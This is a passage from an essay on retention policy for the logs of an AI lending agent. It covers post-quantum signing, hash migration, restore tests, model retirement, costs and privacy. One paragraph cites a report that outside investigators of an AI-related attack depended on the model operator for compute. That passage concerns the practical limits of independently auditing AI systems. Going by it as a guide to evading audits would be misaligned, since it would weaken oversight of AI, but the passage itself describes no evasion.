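The lender has a recent reason to plan for this. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to algorithms that could withstand quantum computers. The US had already moved its federal deadline for the change from 2035 to 2030 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026). But according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic published theoretical results that lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the mathematics behind one family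 of the replacements, which includes the new signature standard ML-DSA. The method doesn't threaten keys of the sizes in use, and Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest algorithms available.

The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. They named financial services among the critical sectors but gave no timetable. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts say there is no evidence AI has cracked modern encryption, but that companies should still adopt the new algorithms quickly.

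The lender can avoid depending on one signature scheme by signing each checkpoint twice. It could use ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a standard that relies only on hash functions. Their smallest signatures are about 2.4 KB and 7.9 KB, so hourly checkpoints would need less than 1 GB of signatures over ten years. The applicant's printed receipt is a bigger problem because an ML-DSA signature and an inclusion proof together no longer fit in a single QR code. The lender would have to print two codes or send her a file.

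When the lender replaces a signing key, the old key should sign the new one, and the new key should also sign the latest checkpoint. If a thief later gets the old key, the witnesses' dated countersignatures still protect everything signed before the theft.

Hash functions need replacing too. SHA-1 was once the usual choice, but researchers published the first theoretical attack on it in 2005, and in 2017 a team produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. To change functions safely, the lender must rehash every stored record while the old function is still secure, then have witnesses sign a checkpoint covering both sets of hashes. If it has already deleted a record, it can only hash the old hash with the new function, which proves when the old hash existed but doesn't make it any harder to forge a matching record. The remaining risk is small because nobody has publicly shown a practical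 way to match a given SHA-1 hash, even though the function is broken for other purposes.

Converting an old record to a new file format changes its hash, so the lender should keep the original bytes, store the converted copy beside them, and archive a small program that can read the old format.

### Testing restoration

A successful backup message shows only that software wrote a file. Each month, somebody outside the logging team should pick 20 decisions at random from across the retention window, restore their records on a clean machine, check the hashes and answer a set question, such as what income the agent read. If 5% of the records were unreadable, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 64% in one test and 95% over three tests.

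The lender should test deletion as well. It can place a hold on a dummy record and confirm that the record survives its expiry date. It can also try to recover a record that should have been deleted, starting with the backups.

### When a vendor closes or a model retires

The lender's contract with its storage company should guarantee an export in an open format, with enough notice to check it. Size shouldn't be a problem, since copying 600 GB takes less than an hour and a half on a one-gigabit connection. The export is more likely to fail by leaving out the proofs, the salts or the index, so the lender should rehearse an export before it needs one. The lender may also close while former applicants can still bring claims, so the policy should name a successor to take over the log and set aside money to pay for it.

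A contract with the storage company can't keep a retired model available. The model's provider may give only 60 days' notice, and the lender should re-run its open disputes in that time. Running 400 disputes 50 times each as recorded and 50 times each with the disputed item changed would cost $4,000 at 10 cents a run. These runs won't help an applicant who complains after the model is gone, but the lender can keep the results of a random sample for comparison.

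### Who pays

The department that runs the agent has a reason to shrink the log if it pays for storage, and no reason to avoid waste if a central budget pays. The lender could charge the department for storage but let the people who set the retention periods decide how much to store. The lender should also pay for storage in advance, so that evidence isn't deleted because of a missed invoice.

The policy should set a separate budget for reading the logs, though money may not be enough. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the METR team investigating the Hugging Face attack repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for faster access to its models. The limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and finally to 400 million. An outside investigator who depends on the operator for computing power can work only as fast as the operator allows, so the policy should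 guarantee a minimum capacity as well as funding.

### A schedule for the lender

With these defaults, and with shared rules stored once so that a full record takes 150 KB, the lender's schedule could look like this:

| Class | Clock starts | Keep for | Size once full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record | Letter to the applicant | 1 year | 548 GB |
| Extract without a name | End of the year of the letter | 3 years | Up to 29 GB |
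| Random 1% of full records, without names | End of the year of the letter | 3 years | Up to 22 GB |
| Records under hold | Case closes | 1 year | About 2 GB |
| Rules, tool descriptions, model versions, monthly totals | Last use | 10 years | Under 1 GB |
| Hashes, checkpoints, deletion records | Date of entry | 10 years | About 3 GB |

The log would level off at about 600 GB and cost about $14 a month to store at AWS's ordinary rate. The three-year period for extracts matches the German time limit for someone who learns of a data protection breach in the year of the decision. If the agent grants a loan, the lender would also copy the extract to the loan file, because repayment problems may appear much later.

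The refused applicant would get different answers depending on when she asked:

| Question | Day 200 | Year 2 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What income did the agent read? | Yes | Yes, from the extract | Only if she kept her receipt |
| What did her payslip say? | Yes | Only from her own copy | Only from her own copy |
| Why did the agent misread it? | Perhaps, if the model still runs | Perhaps, from similar errors in the sample | No |
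| Which rules and model version applied? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did the agent refuse more people in her district? | Yes | Yes | Roughly, from monthly totals |
| Did the lender delete her record on schedule? | It still has the record | Yes | Yes |

If she complains on day 200, the hold keeps her full record until a year after the case closes, and she can still get the first two answers in year two even if she has lost her own papers.

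### The objection that this builds a surveillance archive

Keeping more for longer also creates a database that a thief, a government or a future owner of the lender could use for purposes no applicant agreed to. This is a serious concern here because, at any time, the lender would hold full records on 3.65 million applications and extracts on up to 14.6 million under this schedule. Encryption doesn't protect applicants against a court order or a lender that decides to use the data differently.

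With a 1% yearly chance of a theft costing $10 per application, as assumed earlier, keeping full records for a year instead of 180 days adds about $185,000 to the expected annual loss. That is about $4,200 for each extra complaint the lender could answer from the full record, which is hard to justify when an extract would often be enough. If storing the keys separately from the records cut the chance of a thief getting readable records by 90%, the cost per extra complaint would fall to about $420. A lender that can't keep them separate should delete full records when the legal minimum retention period ends and rely on extracts.

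The lender can also record less about the applicant while keeping the same detail about the agent. An investigator needs to know which document the agent relied on and which figure it took, but rarely needs every payment on a bank statement. If the lender removes irrelevant items before they reach the log, it doesn't have to protect them for a year. It can keep the list that links extracts to names in a separate system with its own keys.

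For some agents, privacy should outweigh the case for long retention. An assistant that reads someone's email, calendar and location produces a log that is close to a diary, and keeping a year of it on a company's servers would be hard to defend for most purposes. The company could keep the full content for 30 to 90 days and the list of actions for longer, but it would lose the explanation for anything discovered after the content was deleted. It could also give the user the encrypted full record and keep only its hash. The user would then decide how long to keep the record, and could still prove what the agent had done.

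However, very short retention also shields the operator from challenges. A lender that deletes everything after 30 days protects its applicants' data from thieves, but it also destroys records that applicants could use to dispute its decisions.
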